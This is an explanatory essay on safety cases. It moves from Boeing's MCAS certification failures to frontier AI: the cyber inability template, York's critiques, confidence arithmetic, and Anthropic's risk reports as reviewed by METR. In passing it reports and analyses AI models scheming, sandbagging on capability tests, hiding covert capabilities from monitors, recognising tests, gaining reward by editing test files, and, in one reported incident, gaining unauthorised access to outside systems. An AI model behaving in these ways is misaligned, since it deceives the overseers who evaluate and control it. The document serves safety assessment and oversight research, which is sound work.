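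After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told crews to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The directive again relied on pilots to diagnose the failure and follow a procedure. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched the trim off, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then activated once more.

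The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives an earlier example of the same weakness. After a Helios Airways crash in 2005, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever the altitude warning horn sounded. The horn later sounded on a flight with an FAA inspector on board, and the crew did not put on their masks.

### Review by the manufacturer's own staff

The FAA, like most aviation authorities, can delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who approve documents on its behalf. Boeing's organisation for doing this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel says that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

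The FAA became less involved with the MAX as certification approached. It had initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It had kept two safety assessments related to MCAS for itself. In December it accepted one and delegated the approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the plane in March.

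Boeing's delegated reviewers were capable of finding the problem. In December 2015, one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, the same engineer recommended further investigation. Participants at a meeting decided that no redesign was necessary, because other systems such as the column shaker would also react to a false reading and MCAS's effect was small in comparison.

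Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had expected crews to manage repeated activations with familiar techniques. The experts had therefore answered a doubt about the pilot assumption by relying on that same assumption. They were also reassured by the other systems' reactions, though those reactions made the failure harder for a crew to recognise. The engineer did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

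The reviewers' working conditions discouraged this. Under Boeing's procedures, they were to try to resolve difficulties inside the company first. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated staff who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's staff blame regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The panel is more restrained, but believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The FAA's own unfinished review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. The committee's criticism may still be right, because the rules did not require Boeing to disclose the slow response in the simulator. The lesson for AI companies that review their own models is to give internal reviewers a direct way to report to someone outside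 the company, and to specify which test results they must report.

### What an assumption register should record

Boeing wrote its assumptions down, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found them in internal "coordination sheets", separate from the database of design requirements, with no obvious process for checking that they remained true. It recommended that the FAA require real support for each assumption, ensure that manufacturers check design changes against existing assumptions, and have them test what happens when pilots do not behave as expected. These recommendations, and the failures behind them, suggest five fields for a register.

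The first is the premise, stated in words that a test could contradict. "The pilot will take immediate action" does not specify which pilots, how quickly, what else might be going wrong, or how often they must succeed. Suppose a sensor fails in this way once in 100,000 flying hours, an invented figure, and the limit for a bad outcome is once in 10 million hours. Crews can then fail to cope in at most 1% of cases. To show this with 95% confidence, 299 randomly chosen crews would have to pass a realistic test without a single failure.

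The second field names an owner, who must have the authority to stop a release or a design change. Someone else should check the evidence, because the owner may also be responsible for the schedule.

The third field lists the evidence, including results that count against the premise, and any tests that nobody has run. If Boeing had recorded only the typical response time of four seconds, the premise would have looked much better supported than it was.

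The fourth lists the claims that depend on the premise. Without this list, an engineer who doubts the four-second assumption may not realise that the decision to use one sensor also depends on it.

The last field lists the changes and events that trigger a new review of the assumption. The table shows all five fields for the assumption about pilots and for one of the residual assumptions behind the recommender's incentive diagram. The recommender's figures are invented.

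| Field | Pilot assumption, as Boeing could have written it in 2016 | Learning claim for the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | When a failed sensor triggers MCAS and all the related alerts, at least 99% of qualified airline crews start correcting within 4 seconds and fully undo every activation | When two posts have predicted clicks within 1% of each other, the trained recommender shows the more polarising one at most 52% of the time |
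| Owner | The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX | The head of recommendations, who can stop a release |
| Evidence | For: FAA guidance; typical simulator response of about 4 seconds. Against: a response of over 10 seconds was catastrophic; NASA found airline pilots slower than the guidance. Missing: tests with all the alerts and a representative sample of airline pilots | For: it chose the more polarising post in 5,080 of 10,000 random test pairs, or 50.8% (95% confidence interval 49.8% to 51.8%). Missing: tests with hundreds of posts to choose from, as on the live site |
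| Claims that fall if it is false | The "major" rating; the decision to rely on one sensor; the claim that repeated activations are no worse than one | The learning claim, and therefore the argument that the recommender is safe enough for six months; the proof about its diagram still stands |
| Reopen if | MCAS gains a wider speed range or more power over the stabiliser; Boeing removes it from the manual; an airline new to the 737 buys the MAX; any crew responds late | Engineers retrain the recommender or the click model; the recommender also starts choosing notifications; the site adds video; an opinion survey exceeds the agreed limit; staff report a run of polarising posts |

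A reviewer could have objected to the pilot entry before certification, because all the evidence in it already existed and the entry left no margin between pilots' typical response time and the time allowed.

The trigger about airlines new to the 737 comes from another assumption that the panel rejected. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience on the previous model, but Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot.

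Design changes should automatically trigger a review of assumptions, because the people making a change may be the least likely to think it matters. Boeing considered high speed the critical condition for MCAS, so it saw no need to revise the safety assessment when it extended the system to low speeds. For an AI agent, new tools, longer unsupervised runs and permission to act without approval are comparable to raising the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser. These changes can also undermine other assumptions, such as that a sandbox isolates the agent.

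Triggers that depend on events during operation work only if people report those events. The day before the Lion Air crash, a third pilot in the cockpit of the same aircraft recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric trim. After landing, the captain logged the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the unexpected stabiliser movement or the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn how the previous one had saved the aircraft. Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed, so it was hard for them to know what to report. Similarly, the staff who handle complaints about the recommender need to know that a run of polarising posts means an assumption must be reviewed, or they may record the complaints as matters of taste.

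## The cyber inability template and its critics in safety engineering

Unlike Boeing, which had to predict how pilots would behave, an AI developer can avoid predicting its model's behaviour if the model is too weak to cause the harm in question, whatever the model's goals or its users' intentions. Researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Most developers relied on inability arguments at the time, often without spelling them out.

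### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

The template's main claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, and every attack must be one or the other.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. The developer should at least test the easiest ways to do harm, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

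Evaluators can't attack a real power grid as an experiment, so they use capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. Suppose non-experts with a search engine solve 10% of these exercises and apprentices solve 40% (invented figures). A model that scores 25% is below the apprentice baseline, so the inability claim stands. But if an attacker later gives the same model better tools and it reaches 45%, the claim is false, even though the developer reported the test accurately. Evaluators therefore have to draw out as much ability as they can through better prompts, extra tools and further training. They could also set a lower threshold as a safety margin, but if it were 20%, this model's original score of 25% would already be too high.

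The template pairs its claims with evidence and with eight defeaters. The table shortens them.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks pose no risk | Monitoring; a protocol for revising the safety case; an emergency protocol for taking the model offline | Harm may outpace the response; the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
| The risk models are the right ones | Work by outside authorities; external review | Some attack methods stay secret for national security reasons |
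| The tasks and thresholds represent real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill levels; expert opinion | Evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly; combined scores may miss real abilities |
| The model scored below the baseline | Test results and a second review of them | None listed |
| Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Records of their methods; independent review; further training on examples | Attackers may have better methods or private data |
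| The model did not hold back | The same further training | A scheming model might get past it |

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the template does not guarantee safety. It compares levels of skill, so a model that let each non-expert attack ten times as many targets without making them more skilled could still pass. They leave this gap to future work, along with attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. They keep the top claim qualitative because a numerical limit would suggest more precision than the tests can give.

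### Why the argument runs out

If the developer's next model scores 55%, extra testing will not restore the argument, and the developer will need a different one. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four types in 2024: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Control arguments rely on safeguards and trustworthiness arguments on the model's own good behaviour, like the later stages of the AI Security Institute's programme. Deference arguments rely on the judgement of a credible AI adviser. Incentive analyses can contribute most to trustworthiness arguments, since these concern what a capable system would choose to do.

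The template already needs one claim of this sort, that the model did not deliberately underperform. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception, and considered it less relevant to misuse by people. A developer can't dismiss the possibility as easily for a more capable model, because a low score could reflect either inability or deliberate underperformance.

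The path criterion from the recommender example applies here. Suppose a model's test answers affect whether the company releases it, and the model values something that can happen only after release. A path then runs from the answers through the release decision to the model's utility, so an optimal agent may gain by scoring badly. If the model's utility depends only on its current test score, no such path exists. This analysis would help a developer choose a training objective, but the developer would still have to show that training had produced a model whose utility depends only on that score.

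Goemans and colleagues rely on further training as evidence instead. They argue that a scheming model could not keep hiding an ability while engineers trained it on successful examples, unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped. They also note that training can fail for ordinary reasons, such as examples poorly suited to the model.

### The criticisms from York

Feakins and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of York, cite this template in their critique of AI safety cases. One of their complaints is that Goemans and colleagues connect the claim about novel attacks directly to three items of evidence, with no argument in between. This is correct, but it applies only to that claim, and elsewhere the template does have arguments between its claims.

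*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, expands this part of the template and shows why the missing argument matters. Their hypothetical version allows one day to detect a novel attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline, for a total of seven days if nobody delays between steps. A further claim is that no novel attack in the past caused more than $1 billion of losses in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. With the reasoning written down, a reviewer can see that the template's seven days include the time taken to detect the attack, while the historical figure leaves out any damage done before detection. Some attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks.

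Feakins and colleagues' broader objection, that AI safety cases come too late in a system's life, also applies to the template. They point out that aerospace systems are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they don't crash when tested. For a language model, such decisions might include removing dangerous material from the training data. Goemans and colleagues say their template is about deployment, and testing the finished model is a natural way to show inability. But Feakins and colleagues' approach suits incentive analysis better, because a theorem about a training objective is most useful before training, when engineers can still change the objective.

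Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis thin. Engineers normally start from a list of hazards, whereas some AI researchers start from a threshold, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only once it could do that much harm. This objection is weaker against the cyber template, which describes specific attackers and targets and suggests standard hazard analysis methods for checking that no major risk is missing. But the template does not require those methods, and it works through only one risk model.

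### York's argument about deceptive alignment

Feakins and colleagues give their own example in GSN. One of its two hazards is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

1. The top goal is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context.
2. The strategy is to deal with each hazardous event on a list. A marker on the diagram calls for a separate argument that the list is complete and relevant.
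3. For deceptive alignment, the goal is that the risk is "sufficiently controlled". The author of the case chooses between two published definitions of the term.
4. The next strategy divides the controls into those applied during development, at deployment and afterwards.
5. In development, the evidence is that debate, or training that rewards sound reasoning steps, made the model's stated reasoning more faithful by X%. At deployment, researchers look inside the model and find signs that it knew it was being tested in under X% of examples. Afterwards, monitors detect unfaithful reasoning with X% accuracy compared with human evaluators.

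Each X is a blank for a developer to fill in, since the diagram is only an example of how to structure the argument. But it gives no reason why any particular figure would be enough. If the share of answers with faithful reasoning rose from 40% to 60%, the developer could report a 50% increase while four answers in ten still had unfaithful reasoning. The monitoring figure is also weak because human evaluators may miss the same deceptive reasoning as the monitor. The argument therefore needs side claims about how much faithfulness is enough and how well people can judge it. An incentive theorem would fit under the development goal, as a reason to expect the chosen training method to discourage deception.

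In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, training a model to reason about safety rules reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues mention the remaining scheming as an example of residual risk that a developer might accept. Whether accepting it would be reasonable depends on how often the model acts. At a rate of 1% per task, an agent would scheme 10,000 times in a million tasks.

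### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at York, had earlier proposed a larger framework that places claims about a model within claims about its use. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top layer is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The middle layer is an argument about the whole system, including the people who operate it. The lowest layer concerns the AI model, with one pattern for models built for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models.

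A system that recommends drug doses for sepsis shows how the layers connect. A sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. Researchers found that a learned policy would have made a large change in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had done so in 3% of the same cases. They retrained the model with information about relative dose changes and a penalty in the training objective for changes above a set size, which cut the rate to 8%.

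The recommender's designers did something close to this when they changed its score. Clinicians identified a hazard, engineers changed the objective to discourage it, and tests then measured what the model had learned. The remaining 8% shows that a better objective doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. Someone would still have to decide whether 8% was acceptable when clinicians' own figure was 3%.

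For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues redraw Clymer's four types of argument in GSN. For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The controls can include the model's trustworthy behaviour and oversight by AI advisers. The cyber template could become one branch of this argument.

The upper layers would add questions that the template leaves out. A hospital that has never used a coding assistant might suffer a ransomware attack that the assistant made easier. Under the ethical argument, the developer has to eliminate cases in which a group bears risk but receives no benefit. Goemans and colleagues assume that somebody else has already weighed the benefits and set the acceptable level of risk. That makes their argument much easier to write and is a sensible division of work for a single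 technical claim, but a regulator deciding on release would need both the technical argument and the weighing of benefits against risk. Habli and colleagues say that the field urgently needs case studies of real systems.

### Greenblatt, Bowen and the replies

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that safety cases will influence companies much and would prefer that companies publish risk reports. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he proposes that each report gather the evidence on a company's current and near-future risks, including incidents and interviews with staff, and list the risks that the evidence cannot rule out. The report need not conclude that the risk is low.

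Greenblatt does not expect companies to write serious safety cases for the risks that worry him most. He shares Leveson's concern about biased judgement, and thinks the bias would be worse at a company that intended to release the model regardless of the safety case. Because experts disagree so much about AI risk, he thinks shared evidence would be more useful to them than one side's argument.

Greenblatt considers a strong objection to his own proposal. If evidence is scarce and companies can avoid looking for it, a company may report that there is no compelling evidence of danger. That sounds like permission to continue, whereas a failed safety case would mean the company cannot show its model is safe, which sounds like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but he expects them to produce bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws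 would lead anyone to act. He would still let a company put a safety case in its risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint is really about how AI researchers have used the method. This answers his point about evidence better than his point about companies. The nuclear inspectorate could stop Nuclear Electric from using Sizewell B's software until it had an acceptable case. Without someone with that power, a York-style safety case could also be used to justify a decision an AI company had already made.

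Dillon Bowen and colleagues raised a different objection in a paper calling on AI companies to report test results from before and after adding safeguards. Feakins and colleagues quote them as writing that under British military standards of 1997, evaluations "only need to confirm a single compelling safety case", after which testing can stop. Suppose a model helps with 80% of harmful requests before safeguards and 5% afterwards. A company that needed only one argument could report only the 5%, and readers would not learn how much the model's safety depended on the safeguards.

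Feakins and colleagues call this a misreading, because the Ministry of Defence expects evaluation to continue until a system leaves service. They are right about what the standard expects, but hardly anyone used the Nimrod safety case after it was completed, so Bowen's concern is reasonable. Publishing both test results would address the concern, and a safety case can include them.

Other researchers are divided too. An informal survey combined two emailed replies with quotations from published work, so it cannot show how common each view is. Clymer, one of the two respondents, expects safety cases to help mostly by making thinking clearer. Working on them had alerted Clymer to failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. For example, a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of being missed by 10,000 tests, but would happen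 about 1,000 times in 100 million conversations. Even so, Clymer prefers risk reports for now because they take less work and are politically easier to adopt. The other respondent, who was anonymous, expected safety cases to help and thought developers should have to provide them. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, thinks the field spends too much effort on methods that companies would adopt only if they were willing to accept high costs.

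Clymer also thinks that developers could become more than 90% confident in the safety of a superintelligent system. They would start with an AI system they trusted, have it help build and check a more capable successor, and repeat the process. If this took ten steps, each with a 99% chance of being sound given that the earlier ones were, the whole chain would have a 90.4% chance of being sound (0.99¹⁰). At 95% per step, the chance would be about 60%.

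### Adding up the doubts

Every safety case with several necessary claims has this problem. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, defers it by estimating confidence numerically only after reviewers have judged the logic and evidence sound.

The most cautious estimate adds the doubts about each claim. The argument fails only if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. An argument with ten claims, each with 5% doubt, therefore has at least a 50% chance of holding. If the claims are independent, multiplying their probabilities instead raises this minimum to about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

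| Confidence in each of ten claims | Guaranteed for the whole | If the claims are independent | If all ten would fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* wrongly describes the cautious estimate as assuming that the claims are independent. The estimate holds whether or not they are, so it is the safer choice for a reviewer who doesn't know.

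Barrett and colleagues applied both calculations to the seven-day argument about novel attacks. The argument contains three claims with evidence, a side claim for each, and a further side claim that nobody delays between steps. They gave these seven items hypothetical probabilities between 60% and 90%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the cautious estimate gives no guaranteed minimum above zero. Multiplying the probabilities gives about 17%. For this small part of the template to reach 95%, each item would need a probability of about 99.3%.

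### When claims share an assumption

The whole argument is more likely to hold when its claims fail together than when they fail independently, but only if the 95% for each claim already includes the chance that the shared assumption is false. Reviewers who assess claims one at a time can easily leave that chance out, so the last column of the table may look more reassuring than it should.

Suppose ten claims about a model's test results are each 99% certain if the model tried its best, and all ten are false if it held back. A reviewer who ignores the possibility that it held back would put the probability that all ten claims are true at 90.4%. If there is a 10% chance that the model held back, the correct figure is 0.9 × 90.4%, or about 81%. Better evidence for the separate claims can't raise that figure above 90%, so the reviewer would do better to spend the time finding out whether the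 model held back.

Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers could raise confidence in a claim by supporting it with two different arguments. As with Sizewell B's two protection systems, the second argument adds much less confidence if both can fail for the same reason.

The template has several connections of this kind. It relies on the same further training to show both that evaluators drew out the model's full ability and that the model did not hold back, so if that training fails, both claims lose support. Barrett and colleagues add that detecting attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline may all depend on the same team and budget. An assumption register would reveal these connections by listing the claims that depend on each assumption.

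### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues found it hard to get credible probabilities. Many of the claims are predictions, such as that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day. They had no panel of experts, so they asked 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini to play expert roles and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, this method's estimates were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

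Barrett and colleagues then asked how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them and 19% for scheming. If the defeaters were independent and developers did nothing about them, the chance that none held would be about 1 in 3,700. They expect developers to remove or reduce most of the defeaters.

Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar estimates, which the researchers count as an advantage. This agreement shows that the method is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because copies of one model share its training and its mistakes. A statement such as "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is also too vague for a probability to mean much.

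Another difficulty is that thorough authors get worse scores. If one team writes down ten claims at 99% and another finds ten more that the argument needs, also at 99%, the guaranteed figure falls from 90% to 80%, even though the second team has described the same system more honestly. A regulator that required only a minimum score would reward authors for leaving assumptions out.

Developers propose monitoring for novel attacks because they can't foresee them. If reviewers doubt the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. Better estimates cannot solve this problem, because the assessment depends on knowing what the attacks might do. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack nobody had predicted.

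Practitioners are sceptical of these calculations. In a 2024 interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had negative views of numerical confidence estimates and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the results mainly for comparisons. In the seven-day argument, removing the doubt about slow detection raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while removing the doubt about executives' willingness to shut down raises it only to 20%. Ranking doubts this way can help a team decide what to investigate first even if nobody believes the 17% figure, provided the ranking holds under reasonable changes to the inputs.

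The same arithmetic shows roughly how much an incentive theorem helps. To guarantee 95% confidence in an argument with ten claims, a developer can allow 0.5% doubt in each. If a machine-checked proof removes all doubt about one claim, the other nine can have about 0.56% each, so the required confidence in each falls only from 99.5% to 99.44%. A proof helps much more if it lets the developer drop other claims. For example, the verifier that approved each plan for the water tank largely removed the need for the learning claim.

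## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic's risk reports fall between the two options Greenblatt compared. In them, the company gathers evidence about the dangers of its own models, as he wanted, but also argues that the danger is small, as it would in a safety case. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of the reports and published its criticisms. Together, the reports and reviews are the most complete practical example so far of a misalignment argument that outsiders have examined.

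### From "very low" to "low"

The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for obligations that the company's safety policy might later impose. They assessed the risk that models then in use would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it very low but not fully negligible. Bowman later discussed the work in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

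In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a sabotage report on its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a broader Risk Report that also covered AI automating research. In April it assessed another model, Mythos Preview, and again called the risk very low, but said it was higher than for previous models and that work on safeguards would have to speed up.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July and focuses mainly on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating had therefore stayed at "very low" while Anthropic believed the risk was growing, and a reader who followed only the ratings would have seen no change until August.

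### The eight claims

Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether anyone has found it and how widespread it is. Known misalignment has already shown up in tests or use. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, affecting the model nearly everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. The misalignment section of the August report contains eight claims about these categories.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement | Evidence it needs |
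|---|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | Tests of what the models can do without anyone noticing |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | A record of the misbehaviour found so far and what it could lead to |
| 3. The models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | Experience with training, and an alignment assessment of these models |
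| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | Searches for situations that bring out bad behaviour |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely | Trials of monitoring, sandboxes and code review |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | The same trials, against a model that might evade safeguards everywhere |
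| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes, with no probability word | A search for missing routes to catastrophe |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low | Controls on who can alter a model or its training |

Claim 5 has four parts. Three cover Anthropic's own use of its models: reversible harm, irreversible harm, and "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work on many tasks without any one failure standing out. In each of these, Anthropic thinks safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The fourth covers customers' use, where Anthropic considers catastrophe less likely than inside the company but is less confident that safeguards would prevent it.

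A catastrophe of this type requires a misaligned model and safeguards that fail to contain it. Claims 2, 4 and 5 deal with misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, and claims 3 and 6 deal with misalignment that is unknown and pervasive. Claim 8 deals with sabotage by people. Claim 7 is the side claim that there is no other route to catastrophe, like "these are the only serious hazards" in the kettle's safety case. Claim 1 supports several of the others, because tests and monitoring work better on a model that cannot hide what it is doing.

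Anthropic devotes about twelve pages to claim 3 and less than one to claim 6, though some of the ten pages on claim 5 presumably also support claim 6. A reviewer might still reasonably start with claim 6, because it is the last defence if the worst kind of misalignment is present.

### How "unlikely" becomes "very unlikely"

Claim 3 has four sub-claims.

- 3.1: Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment unlikely.
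- 3.2: Experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial makes it somewhat unlikely.
- 3.3: The training processes used for these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced unknown pervasive misalignment.
- 3.4: The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four sub-claims. That can be correct if they contribute separate evidence, but the first three overlap. They are all reasons to expect a good result before anyone tests the model, and earlier models came out of similar training. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Multiplying all four figures would give 0.2%, but this would be a mistake because they are estimates of the same probability, not the probabilities of separate failures that must all occur.

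It would be better to combine the first three into one starting estimate, say 20%, and then add the test results. Suppose the alignment assessment misses pervasive misalignment 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of misalignment is

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%.

If safeguards would then fail 40% of the time, which fits "somewhat likely to be mitigated", the chance of catastrophe in this branch of the argument is at most 1.9%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that a misaligned model would certainly attempt something catastrophic. Still, judgements of this kind cannot show that the risk is close to the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case.

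Anthropic lists four limitations, and each would serve as a defeater for a particular claim.

1. The models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. This defeats claim 1 and weakens the claims that depend on it.
2. Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. This undercuts sub-claim 3.1, because earlier models would then be a poor guide.
3. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This undercuts sub-claim 3.4. If the assessment missed misalignment 60% of the time instead of 20%, the 4.8% would become 13%.
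4. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This defeats claim 4.

Claim 1 deserves the most attention because the estimated risk depends heavily on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities, that a misaligned model with such capabilities would pass the assessment 80% of the time, and that safeguards would fail against it 90% of the time. The chance of catastrophe then rises from 1.9% to 3.4%, and half of that 3.4% comes from the case in which the models have these capabilities. Further work on claim 1 would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than a few extra alignment tests that a covertly capable model could also pass.

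### Claim 3.3 is an incentive claim

Arguing for sub-claim 3.3 requires working out what the training rewarded and whether a model with hidden aims would have received more reward than a model without them. The corresponding part of the February report, also titled *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), was headed "Training incentives". The reasoning is an incentive analysis in words, without a diagram or theorem.

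A formal version could make part of it checkable. Suppose a model is trained to write code and earns reward when the code passes a set of tests. If the model can edit the test file, a diagram of the task has a path from the model's action through the file to the reward, so the task can give the model a control incentive on the tests. If the model cannot write to the file, that path is absent, and by Everitt and colleagues' result no policy can gain reward through the file. Engineers could draw such a diagram for each type of training task and record a reason for every missing arrow.

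The diagrams should also include staff decisions. For example, reward may depend only on the current task, while the company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on an alignment test. The diagram then needs a path from the model's test answers through the choice of version, because this selection could favour a version that is good at passing the test. Similarly, a manager who compares versions of the recommender by real clicks brings back the incentive to shift opinions.

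Reviewers could check a random sample of the tasks. If one task in a thousand contained an unwanted path, a sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including at least one such task, and a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance. An automated search of the diagrams could cover every task, but it would find only paths the engineers had drawn.

The analysis could not establish the sub-claim, which is about what training actually produced. Two models might earn identical rewards on every training task and still have different goals in situations that training never covered, as in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown. Language models also learn much by imitating text, and during that stage they get no reward for influencing their surroundings, so a diagram of rewards omits much of what shapes them.

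In the example above, suppose half of the initial 20% came from unwanted incentives that a correct set of diagrams could rule out. The starting estimate would fall to 10%, and the estimate after a clean assessment would fall from 4.8% to 2.2%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the assessment would still be needed.

### How METR reviewed the early reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for the pilot. Reviewers could also ask many parts of the company directly for information. They disputed some details but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic's report (2025) mostly used evidence from before 20 August, when the company finished the main draft for review. The company then made some changes in response to the reviewers.

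METR tested the argument in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report with access to five passages that Anthropic did not intend to make public. It also drew on its own measurements of the model, including the model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person.

METR disagreed most about the alignment assessment, the evidence that corresponds to sub-claim 3.4 in the August report. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and inferred there might be more.

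This is a good way to check a test whose misses normally go unnoticed. Suppose reviewers knew of 50 bad behaviours from other sources, and the assessment had found 40 of them. Its miss rate for behaviour of that kind would be about 20%. The miss rate for a severe, hidden problem could be much higher, because a model has more reason to conceal it, so 20% is better treated as a minimum.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided whether to release the model.

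The deployment record is also fairly weak evidence, for the same reason that the Nimrod's flying record was. If a dangerous model had only a one-in-ten chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks, getting through those weeks without one would lower a 5% probability that the model is dangerous to about 4.5%. A model that would cause harm only when it had a better opportunity would also get through those weeks without an incident.

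### Keeping the first version

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report while METR was reviewing it. METR therefore published two reviews, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March version, with an appendix on how the reviews differ. It advised readers to use the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. METR also promised a further review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion.

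Publishing both lets readers judge how good a company's reasoning was before it had help. They couldn't do this if the company corrected every fault before publication and the reviewer described only the corrected text. The quality of the company's unaided reasoning matters because it makes many decisions that no outsider reviews.

METR did the same for the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR still concluded in its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), that the report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without believing that the risk is high, and if the developer bears the burden of proof, it would be enough to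 return the case to the developer.

Preparing evidence for a reviewer can also expose mistakes before the reviewer sees it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company found some that its own search had missed. Those transcripts led the company to a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to outside systems during a test.

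### The two reviews of the August report

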